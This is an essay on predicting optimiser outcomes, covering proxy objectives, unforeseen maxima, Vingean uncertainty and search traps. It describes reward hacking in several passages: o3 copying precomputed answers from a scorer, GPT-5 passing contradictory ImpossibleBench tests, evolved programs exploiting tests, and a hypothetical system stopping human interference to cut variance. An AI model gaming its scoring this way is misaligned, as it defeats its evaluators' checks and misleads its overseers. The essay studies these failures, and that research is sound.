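Russell's word "often" is important, because optimisation pushes an omitted variable in a particular direction only if moving it that way raises the score or frees a resource that can. The size of the faces meets this condition, but their colour might not. In Bassi's diet, the nine nutrients in surplus ended up at between 106 and 308 per cent of their requirements. The objective didn't reward having more or less of them, so their levels depended on which foods were cheap. Taste was also missing from the objective, but the diet is not the worst-tasting one possible,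 because many unpleasant foods are expensive.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a precise version of Russell's remark. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is fully in use, raising one means lowering another. A machine maximises a *proxy*, an objective that increases with some of the attributes but ignores at least one.

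The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resource to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

An attribute's lowest value may still be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's well-being ends up below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Also, for any level of well-being, the set of possible states at least that good must be *compact*, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

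To see why this second condition matters, suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10 and the person's well-being is their sum. A machine that maximises the first attribute will lower the second by as much as it raises the first, so well-being will stay at 10 however far this goes. The person becomes worse off only if the gain in the first attribute is eventually worth less than the loss in the second, for instance because each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last.

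Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their satisfaction is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. The table shows what happens if diversity and well-being start high, with revenue always equal to quality and diversity always equal to well-being.

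| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Designers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the designers' total rise together. Then the total falls, and the last 1 per cent improvement in the proxy lowers the total by almost 2 points. Someone who saw only the first stage would expect further optimisation to help.

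The loss in this example is limited, however. The machine has no reason to take diversity below zero, because a diversity of −3 has the same square as a diversity of 3 and so uses as much of the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the conditions of their second theorem, but the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource. Whether optimising a proxy is disastrous or just disappointing depends on whether this assumption holds at very low values.

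### When the best solution is not at an edge

When Dantzig presented linear programming at a meeting in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear". According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Dantzig (2024), the mathematician John von Neumann replied that people should use the model if their problem satisfied its axioms and leave it alone otherwise. A forecaster should likewise check that a problem satisfies the axioms before predicting that its solution will lie at a corner.

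Suppose someone has 10 hours to divide between two activities. If the first earns 3 points an hour and the second earns 2, the best score comes from spending all 10 hours on the first. But if x hours on the first earn 3√x points and y hours on the second earn 2√y, each additional hour on an activity adds fewer points than the one before, and the best division is about 6.9 hours on the first and 3.1 on the second. The garden's best rectangle was also away from the edges of its option space, because lengthening one pair of sides shortened the other.

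Diminishing returns prevent extreme values only for the variables that the objective includes. The person should still give no time to a third activity that earns no points, since any time it took would come from the other two. On the recommendation website, revenue and quality both end up at 7.07, while diversity and well-being, which the objective omits, fall to zero.

It might seem safer to aim for an ordinary value instead of a maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI system that should produce exactly 15 widgets and gets a score of −(v − 15)² for producing v. Its expected score is

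−variance − (average − 15)².

An ordinary production method could make the second term zero, but the system could still raise its score by reducing the variance. To do this, it could build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, or stop people from interfering. Although the target for widgets is modest, the best score requires an extreme value for the variance, which is zero.

How far the system goes depends on the penalty for those precautions. Suppose that with k backup machines the variance is 4/k. If backup machines carry no penalty, the system should always add another. If each one carries a penalty of 0.04, the total loss is 4/k + 0.04k, which is lowest at 10 machines. A penalty can therefore keep the solution moderate, as long as it covers every way of reducing the variance. If threatening a supplier also makes production more reliable and carries no penalty, the system may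 do that instead.

### Patching the objective

Arbital's article offers the hypothesis that most simple patches only move the optimum to a different edge. Its main example is a machine that has to fill a cauldron and floods the building because its objective gives a higher score for more water. If the designers forbid the machine to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the rest. If they give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by repeatedly refilling the cauldron.

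The designers could instead let the machine accept any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Flooding the building would still qualify, and Arbital argues that the machine might choose it if any part of its planning ranks plans by some other score, such as how little disk space they need. Estimating how likely that is would require knowing how the machine generates plans and which ones it considers first.

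Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which prevents a suitable proxy from making the person worse off. But on the website in the table, this also rules out any improvement, because diversity and well-being take up so much of the resource that revenue and quality cannot rise. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. The designers would have the machine raise revenue and quality to 5 each and then stop, with a total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the machine wastes none of the resource and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective from the start.

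Limiting how far the machine can optimise may also help, though in practice somebody has to find the right limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a robot with random controls will probably fall over and stay there. They also prove that limiting the system's capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, much as the website does best when its proxy score is 10 instead of 14.14.

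Marklund and colleagues add that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Arbital argues, however, that such successes are weak evidence about more capable systems, which can find options that earlier ones could not reach.

Diet planners have had more success than Dantzig did at preventing extreme diets by adding constraints. In the three-food example, suppose the shopper refuses to eat more than one unit of B. The cheapest diet is then 2/3 of a unit of A, one of B and 5/6 of C, at a cost of 7.67. The limit adds a third constraint, so the cheapest diet can include a third food, which restores the balanced meal for an extra 0.24.

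Foytik (1974), in *The Economy Diet*, did this on a larger scale for two married couples in California. With only nutritional minimums, the cheapest diet contained six or seven foods. Foytik added 35 requirements to make the meals more palatable, such as a minimum amount of meat and a maximum amount of rice. The resulting shopping lists had more than 20 items, including chicken, eggs, noodles, orange juice and coffee, and cost about a third as much as the government's low-cost food plan. Foytik could write suitable limits because he knew what American families ate and which cheap foods they would refuse in large quantities. Even so, several amounts were at the limits he set. Both couples got the maximum of 12 pounds of bananas a month, and the older couple also got the maximum of cabbage and onions.

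## Options the forecaster does not think of

Unlike Foytik, forecasters often do not know which options the search might pick, and the process then chooses something they never considered. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* defines this situation with two sets of options. The forecaster considers a set N, ranks its members by the objective U, and expects the process to choose the best of them, a. The process searches a larger set M, which contains a and also an option b that the forecaster left out, with

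U(b) > U(a).

Here b is an unforeseen maximum. If the outcomes are uncertain, the comparison is between expected scores.

The definition also involves V, the forecaster's own standard of what is good. Someone who proposes an objective for an AI system usually believes both that a has the highest U and that a is good by V. The belief about U is false if b exists, but this does harm only if b is much worse than a by V. A gardener who does not know about the wall would be glad to learn of the semicircle against it, even though it is an unforeseen maximum.

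A forecaster with an incomplete list can still make a weaker forecast. If the process can find everything in N, it will score at least U(a), because adding options never lowers the maximum. For example, a forecaster who has thought only of circles can safely predict that a capable gardener with 40 metres of fence will enclose at least 127 square metres, but not that the garden will be round.

### Why people might miss the best option

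Yudkowsky explained the group selectionists' mistake by saying that a brain searches for options its owner would like. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* applies this explanation to people who propose goals for AI systems, but also raises the objection that chess players regularly look for their opponent's best move, which is the move they least want to see. They couldn't do this if brains could search only for options their owners would like.

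According to the article, taking someone else's perspective may require an extra mental step, which people may skip when they feel warmly towards an AI system. The step may also be easier with familiar goals. Most people can imagine an opponent who wants them to lose, or an AI system that hates them. A goal such as producing as many smiles as possible, whether or not they belong to anyone, may be harder to imagine because our ancestors never had to deal with a person who had it.

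People may miss an option for reasons other than disliking it. They may overlook options that break everyday generalisations, such as the rule that molecule-sized objects do not solve most problems. Or they may stop thinking too soon. Making people happy produces smiles, so they conclude that a system that maximises smiles will make people happy, and never ask whether something else would produce more smiles. Arbital suggests that this second explanation fits the people it has in mind, who seemed not to have searched for alternatives at all.

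These explanations predict different mistakes. If dislike is the cause, people should find harmless strange options more easily than unpleasant ones. If strangeness is the cause, they should miss both. If they stop searching too soon, asking them whether anything scores higher should help a great deal. Arbital has no experiment that separates these possibilities, and describes its account as an attempt to psychologise.

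The earlier cases give little support to the idea that forecasters miss options because they dislike them. Wynne-Edwards knew that guppies ate their young. A forecaster could easily have missed slow development in Wade's beetles, even though it was harmless. Dantzig had no reason to avoid thinking about bouillon cubes before he tasted them.

Arbital also reports that people often resist even after someone names a better-scoring option, which suggests that they had not merely forgotten to look. One suggested reason is that they hear the criticism as an attack on something good. A universe containing only apple pie would be bad, but saying so is not a criticism of apple pie. Similarly, smiles can be valuable even if a system that maximises only smiles would be dangerous.

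### Rewarding progress in compression

In October 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke about curiosity at the Singularity Summit in New York. During the questions, Yudkowsky objected that the goal Schmidhuber described had an unforeseen maximum. Yudkowsky was still using the exchange as an example seven years later.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, had already set out the theory. An agent records everything it senses and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward for finding one is the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward, because one short formula compresses many observations of falling objects. Schmidhuber argued that science, art, music and jokes are all by-products of this drive. For example, a listener gains nothing from a song they have just heard ten times, or from one so unfamiliar that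 it sounds like noise, so they should pick something new whose pattern they can learn quickly.

A later web page, Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, gives a formula. If L(t) is the number of bits the agent needs at time t to encode some piece of data, its reward at that time is

L(t − 1) − L(t).

The rewards for one piece of data add up to its length at first minus its length at the end, because all the intermediate lengths cancel. So no piece of data can earn more than the number of bits it took up at first. It gets close to this limit if it looks completely random at first and then turns out to contain almost nothing.

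The table compares four inputs of a million bits each. The figures for the song are invented.

| Input | Bits needed at first | Bits needed in the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Random noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A song in a new style | 600,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Encrypted zeros, with the key revealed later | 1,000,000 | about 300 | about 999,700 |

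The last row is Yudkowsky's answer. He suggested that the agent would build devices that choose a secret key at random, use it to encrypt a highly regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveal the key. Until the key is revealed, the agent cannot distinguish the stream from noise. Afterwards it needs to store only the key, perhaps 256 bits, and a few bits to identify the procedure. It can repeat this with new keys as often as it likes. A law of nature that saved ten million bits would save about as much as ten of these messages, and the agent could discover it only once.

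Yudkowsky called this the maximum of Schmidhuber's objective in a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. By the calculation above, it is at least very close to the maximum, since the encrypted zeros get more than 99.9 per cent of the highest possible score for a million bits.

Someone could have found the exploit from the objective, and Schmidhuber had most of what he needed to do so. In 1990, he rewarded curious agents for their prediction errors. Such an agent would seek out noise, where its errors would always stay high, so in 1991 he changed the reward to improvement in prediction, which noise does not allow. The remaining loophole was data that resembles noise and later becomes predictable. *Driven by Compression Progress* includes an example, the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical learner even though a very short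 program produces all of them.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes and analyses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, a program expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random, and the agent later learns the seed. With n = 30, the agent could then replace about a billion bits with the 30-bit seed and a short program.

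Whether this earns a reward depends on whether the agent counts running time as well as description length. If it counts only length, then before learning the seed it could already store a short piece of the sequence and an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces that piece. This description takes about n bits, so learning the seed does not shorten it. If the agent adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, Looks calculates that the gain is at most about log n, which is only 5 bits when n is 30.

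But Schmidhuber intended the reward for agents with limited computing power. Finding a 256-bit key could take such an agent up to about 10⁷⁷ tries, so in practice it could not use the short description until the key was revealed, and revealing it would earn almost the full reward. Schmidhuber's web page also describes the reward as a saving in both "bits & time". If an agent could complete the search, revealing the key would still save it the entire search time.

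Looks proposes weighting data by kind, with no weight for sequences like Rayhawk's and some weight for books or faces. He admits this is less elegant. It also requires somebody to decide what is worth understanding, which the original principle was supposed to explain.

Neither of Yudkowsky's accounts gives a reply from Schmidhuber, and Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the problem but doesn't report his view. Schmidhuber may also have claimed less than Yudkowsky remembered. Arbital describes him as proposing the best and most moral goal for an AI. In his 2008 paper, however, he adds curiosity to external rewards, and writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that others set them. A report that The New Atlantis (2009) published during his talk covers intelligence, art and humour but mentions no proposal about morality. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on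 risks from AI* (2011), he expected users to give AI systems many different goals, and wrote that the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

The objection also applies to the more modest proposal. Schmidhuber recommended curiosity especially for agents that rarely receive outside rewards, and suggested adding the curiosity reward to the outside reward as one way to combine them. An agent with a steady supply of newly revealed keys could then get more reward from them than from the problems it was supposed to solve.

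### Exploits on record

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for moving quickly over the ground, and some evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over instead of walking. In another project, a program for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests only checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so the repaired routine passed by returning an empty list. A third project evolved controllers to brake landing aircraft gently. Some controllers applied a force so large that the simulator could not represent it and recorded it as zero.

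A forecaster could have predicted the falling creatures by asking what moves fast without walking, and the empty list by asking which list can never be out of order. To predict the enormous braking force, the forecaster would have needed to know how the simulator stored large numbers. That is a fact about the option space, and studying the objective for longer would not have revealed it.

These stories are poor evidence of how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises. The evaluation organisation METR later measured rates in language models. It reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was probably that o3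 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks, though METR had also checked those attempts more thoroughly.

In one of these tasks, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. A forecaster would have found it hard to predict the exact method, but not hard to predict that o3 might copy an existing answer. The objective rewarded producing a correct answer quickly, and copying an answer is faster than calculating it.

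*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives a clearer measure of the problem because its tests contradict the written instructions for each programming task, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. It is easy to predict how a model would pass these tests, since the researchers had removed every honest way to do so. The rate shows how often GPT-5 cheated when it could not pass otherwise, not how often it would cheat on an ordinary task. Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-5, so neither figure is an estimate for current systems.

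### Making the list longer

A forecaster can look for exploits by asking what the easiest way to raise the score is. For Schmidhuber's objective, the forecaster would ask which input loses the most bits for the least effort, without mentioning art or science. This way, the forecaster replaces the objective's attractive name with the quantity it measures, as Dantzig could have done with "fullness".

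It also helps to read the objective as an opponent would. Chess players do this, and Arbital suggests that others may not. In the informal description in Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, the agent gets a reward whenever it saves bits, with no mention of a penalty for losing them. An opponent would notice that an agent able to tamper with its own memory could forget how to compress its data, learn again, and collect the reward twice. The formula on Schmidhuber's web page prevents this by giving a negative reward of the same size for forgetting.

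Yudkowsky proposed his exploit in a question session and needed no special equipment to find it. If Rayhawk found his version independently, that is some evidence that a critical reader could be expected to find it. But people tell such stories because the critic succeeded. They rarely record cases where a critic looked for an exploit and found none, and the system later found one.

Two people who search separately for exploits can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose the first lists 12, the second lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second person has found a third of the first person's exploits. If they have also found a third of all the exploits, there are about 30 in total, and 12 that neither person has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of a later catch are marked. The estimate for exploits will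 usually be too low, because a strange option is hard for both people to think of.

Forecasters can sometimes prove that they have not missed a better option. The isoperimetric inequality shows that a free-standing 40-metre fence encloses the most area when it forms a circle, so nobody needs to list the other shapes. When the best listed option scores far below a proven limit, as the song does in the table, a better option may exist. Such a proof covers only the options it describes, so this one does not rule out enclosing more area by using an existing wall as one side.

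Running a search before anything important depends on the result can reveal exploits that nobody has imagined. Dantzig's early menus revealed such exploits because the computer chose from the same list of foods that it would use for the final diet.

A weaker search may miss the exploits that a stronger one will find. MIRI's *AI Alignment* compares testing an AI system before it becomes more capable to drawing balls from one barrel and then switching to another. Drawing only black and white balls from the first barrel doesn't show that the second has no green ones. In Yudkowsky's invented example, a system that has to produce smiles can at first only do it by making people happy. After an upgrade, its search finds the option of giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for drugs, and after another upgrade the search finds the option of altering people's brains to produce their own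 opiates. Each version passes its tests because the next option is not yet available. The sorting routine could have passed a smaller trial in the same way, if the trial had ended before any candidate returned an empty list.

Varying the objective shows which details a forecast depends on. When Looks changed how Rayhawk's agent counts running time, the reward for learning a 30-bit seed fell from about a billion bits to 5 or none. A forecaster who finds such a large difference should settle that detail before predicting anything else. If many reasonable versions of the objective lead to the same option, the forecast is more secure, although every version may leave out the same thing.

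Designers can make M smaller instead of making N larger. Arbital favours specifying which kinds of plan an AI system may use over listing the plans it may not use. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models reduced cheating to almost nothing, since the models could no longer see what they would have to imitate. However, restrictions can also remove good options that nobody had thought of. A rule that allowed only free-standing fences would make the circle a reliable forecast, but it would halve the largest area the gardener could enclose.

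All of this evidence comes from particular cases. A better test would be to train one of two groups in these methods, ask both groups to predict exploits of the same objectives, and then run the optimisation to see which exploits appear.

### Predicting the result without the steps

Any list the forecaster makes will leave out some options. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because air conditioners rely on facts about the world that nobody knew yet. They could still correctly predict that a skilled engineer from the future would cool the house if asked.

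Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as becoming less sure of an optimiser's exact actions, but more sure of their result, as the optimiser becomes more capable. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a person of superhuman intelligence.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that he cannot predict the moves of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The most he could do is look for the best move himself, and he would make the same guess for any weaker grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of how the game will end.

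A friend's drive to the airport works the same way. A visitor who does not know the city cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict the destination before getting into the car. To do so, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the streets, but not where the friend lives.

Yudkowsky uses calibration to argue that a person who cannot predict the moves need not be ignorant of the game. Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, has 20 legal moves. Someone who knows nothing about chess can give each a 5 per cent chance and be calibrated.

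Arbital then describes another player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the forecaster's probabilities for Deep Blue. The forecaster has the same expectations about each player's next move, but should expect very different games. Suppose the forecaster always assigns a total of 5 per cent probability to losing moves, because the forecaster cannot tell them from good moves that look equally unlikely. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Deep Blue examines the moves and will avoid most or all of the losing ones.

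The forecaster should also interpret an unexpected move differently depending on which player makes it. Suppose the forecaster thinks an ordinary move gives Deep Blue a 60 per cent chance of winning and a strange one gives it 30 per cent. If RandomBlue makes the strange move, its chance of winning is probably about 30 per cent. If Deep Blue makes it, the forecaster should suspect that the move gives a better than 60 per cent chance, although the ordinary move may also be worse than it looked. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a notice about Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on such moves, quotes his remark about a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

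In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict every decision could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof rules out only perfect prediction of every decision by an unaided person. Such a person could still predict some decisions, such as the only legal move in a chess position. Somebody with a copy of the program could also predict its choices by running it, without being any smarter. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and quotes others who think that physical laws or economic competition would make parts of a superintelligence's behaviour predictable.

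Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. But a person can know something about all of a system's possible actions without knowing which one it will take. For example, a chess program's next move may be hard to predict, but it will be legal if the program's built-in rules allow only legal moves. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine for every program whether it will produce a particular output. But engineers can restrict themselves to building programs whose relevant behaviour they are able to prove. The proof does not settle whether anyone can do this for a very capable AI system.

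Vingean forecasts fail if the forecaster is wrong about the optimiser's objective. The visitor who trusts a friend to reach the airport will be wrong if the city has two airports and the friend is thinking of the other one. The friend's skill makes the mistake worse, because a poor driver might have got lost and asked. The forecaster also has to know how capable the optimiser is compared with the difficulty of the task. It is fairly safe to forecast that Kasparov will beat a grandmaster, but not that he will beat a player as good as he is.

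In a game small enough to analyse completely, the uncertainty about actions disappears. Anyone who knows how to play noughts and crosses well can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the system is confined to the game, since a computer could also win by paying a bystander to hit its opponent. A program that is less capable than people overall can still find options they miss if it searches where they do not look, as the simulated creatures did when they fell over.

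Even a correct Vingean forecast gives little information about anything the objective leaves out. The eleventh-century householder could predict a cooler room, but not that the machine would heat the air outside or use electricity. Someone who understood Schmidhuber's reward and trusted the agent's ability could have predicted enormous progress in compression. That forecast would be true whether the agent discovered new laws of physics or did nothing but decrypt zeros.

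## What the search can reach

We can predict that an optimiser will score well without predicting how, but only if its search can reach a high score. The gardener who adjusted a rectangle by a metre at a time could never reach the semicircle, because each step produced another rectangle. Even if a search's steps could lead to the best option, the search can miss it if scores get worse along the way before they improve.

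### A trap on four bits

Suppose each candidate is a four-bit string. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones, so 0000 scores 3 and 0111 scores 0. *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* uses this *trap function* to test search programs.

Suppose the search compares the four strings one flip away from its current string, moves to the best of them if it scores higher, and otherwise stops. From a string with three ones, the best neighbour is 1111. From a string with two ones, adding another lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing one raises it to 2. The search therefore removes both ones and stops at 0000, which is a local optimum because all its neighbours score lower, at 2. Only 1111 and the four strings with three ones lead to 1111. The other 11 of the 16 starting points lead to 0000, so someone who knew only the objective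 and forecast 1111 would be wrong for those 11.

The trap gets worse as the string gets longer. With n bits, let the string of all ones score n and every other string score n − 1 minus its number of ones. The search then reaches the global optimum from only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ starting points. For n = 20, that is 21 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.002 per cent.

Learning which bits go with high scores does not help. Four-bit strings that begin with 0 score 1.5 on average, and those that begin with 1 score 1.125. The pattern holds even for three bits, as strings that begin with 000 average 2.5 and those that begin with 111 average 2. A program that builds new strings from the parts that seem to do best will therefore also move towards 0000, unless it treats all four bits as a unit.

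*iBOA* (2008) joins many such traps and adds their scores. Ten traps make a 40-bit string with one global optimum and 1,023 other local optima. The one-flip search reaches the global optimum from about one in 113,000 starting points. Its average final score is still about 33 out of 40, because each group of four bits ends with a score of either 3 or 4. A forecaster who knows the search can predict roughly that score, with about seven of the ten groups at 0000, but someone who knows only the objective would predict 40 ones.

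### Steps, losses and time

To judge whether a search will escape a trap, a forecaster needs to know how large its steps are, where it starts, what variation is available to it, how long it runs, how noisy its scores are, and whether every step must improve the score. The table shows the effect of step size on the four-bit trap.

| Most bits flipped in one step | Strings to compare at each step | Starting points that lead to 1111 |
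|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 of 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 of 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 of 16 |

A search that can flip all four bits at once always succeeds, but only because it compares every string. With 20 bits, it would have to compare more than a million strings. It could try large steps at random instead, but *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) points out that the search must flip all the bits together to leave the local optimum, and that this becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of bits grows. If each of 20 bits has a 1 in 20 chance of flipping, they all flip at once about once in 10²⁶ attempts, while picking whole strings at random would find the best one in about a million.

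A search can also cross the gap in small steps if it sometimes accepts a loss. Suppose each try flips one of the four bits at random, and the search keeps every gain and accepts a one-point loss one time in ten. Starting from 0000, it takes about 2,000 tries on average to reach 1111. The forecast therefore depends on how long the search runs. After 100 tries it has probably not found 1111, and after 20,000 it almost certainly has.

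Noise can have a similar effect, because a measurement error can make a worse string look better. But noise can also hide small improvements that the search needs.

Starting from several points helps if the trap is small. Ten searches from random strings have a 98 per cent chance that at least one reaches 1111, but for the 20-bit trap the chance is 0.02 per cent. A search can also run out of variation. If every string in a population begins with 0 and new strings come only from recombining old ones, the search will never produce 1111.

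### The nerve that goes the long way round

The *recurrent laryngeal nerve* connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box. In a giraffe, it runs down the neck into the chest, loops round a large blood vessel near the heart, and comes back up. *A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012) gives the length of this route as nearly 5 metres in the tallest giraffes, whose necks are up to 2.4 metres long. A shorter route is possible, since another nerve runs much more directly from the brain to the larynx.

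The detour begins in the embryo, where the nerve forms on the tail side of the arteries near the heart. There is no neck yet, so the route is short. As the neck develops, the heart moves down into the chest and its vessels pull the nerve along. A mutation that lengthens the neck by a centimetre therefore adds about two centimetres of nerve, which is probably a small disadvantage compared with the benefit of a longer neck. To remove the detour, a mutation would have to move the nerve to the other side of the vessels while keeping both working.

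Variation of that kind is extremely rare. Fewer than 1 per cent of people have a direct nerve on the right, and they also have an abnormal artery to the right arm. About 0.04 per cent have one on the left, and their internal organs are always reversed from left to right. In both groups the nerve on the opposite side still loops round the aorta, so neither variant would give a population direct nerves on both sides even if everyone had it. Wedel knows of no four-limbed animal, living or extinct, that has evolved such a pair.

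Wedel applied this reasoning to the dinosaur *Supersaurus*, whose neck was at least 14 metres long. All living four-limbed animals share the detour, so he inferred that *Supersaurus* had it too, with nerve cells at least 28 metres long. A prediction based only on the fastest route for signals would have been less than a metre. No fossil confirms Wedel's figure, but the pattern behind it has no known exception.

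Wedel does not estimate how much the detour harms a giraffe, and larger, better-insulated nerve fibres make up for some of the delay. Selection for a shorter nerve may therefore be weak, which would also help the detour persist.

### Thompson's circuit

Engineers can sometimes change the scoring so that it rewards the intermediate steps. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a program that evolved an electronic circuit to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Thompson used 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire, and gave them no clock or other external way to time the signal. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

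A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible strings. The program began with 50 random strings, loaded them onto the chip in turn, and measured their output. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones from parents with good scores, often by combining two parents. It also changed an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 measurements, which took two to three weeks.

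Thompson's earlier experiments failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a 1, so small improvements towards a working circuit did not raise the score. He then scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. But circuits that merely copied the input to the output got a small score from a quirk of the measurement, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson removed this local optimum by giving the two tones weights that differed by less than 1 per cent, so that copying scored zero.

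None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to the two tones. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. A forecaster who correctly predicted the final circuit would still have been wrong about what the search produced for most of the run.

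Only 32 cells affected the final circuit's performance. Some had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally avoid such effects because they cannot calculate them for a whole circuit. The program could use them because it only had to measure whether a circuit worked.

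The result also depended on the conditions during the search. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range the chip had gone through, but not outside it. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. A forecaster who treated all parts of the chip as identical, as its designers intended, would have expected no loss.

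### Why simple outputs often appear first

A search can only keep candidates that it generates. In many systems, different inputs lead to the same output, as when many gene sequences produce the same molecular shape. If a million sequences produce one shape and ten produce another, random mutation will usually find the first shape much sooner.

The common outputs are often simple. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a monkey at a typewriter. The monkey is extremely unlikely to type a particular sequence of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, 21 correct characters are enough to make it print "01" 500 times. A sequence with no pattern needs a much longer program, so it comes up far less often.

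This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an approximate upper limit on how often an output appears:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

Here x is an output, and P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input produces it. K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate that length exactly, so the researchers estimate it from how much a standard compression method shortens x. The positive constant a sets how steeply the limit falls as complexity rises, and b moves the whole limit up or down. Both depend on the system but not on the output.

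Dingle and colleagues estimate *a* by dividing the base-two logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among those outputs. They assume *b* is about zero unless they have samples to estimate it from. A forecaster can therefore get a rough limit without knowing much about the system.

They tested the limit on RNA, a chain molecule that folds into different shapes. There are about 10³³ possible RNA sequences with 55 letters, but only about 10¹³ folded shapes. They folded 20,000 random sequences with a computer model and estimated how many sequences lead to each shape. With a = 0.32 and b = 3.2, the limit described the results well. At that value of a, ten more bits of complexity lower a shape's maximum probability by a factor of about nine.

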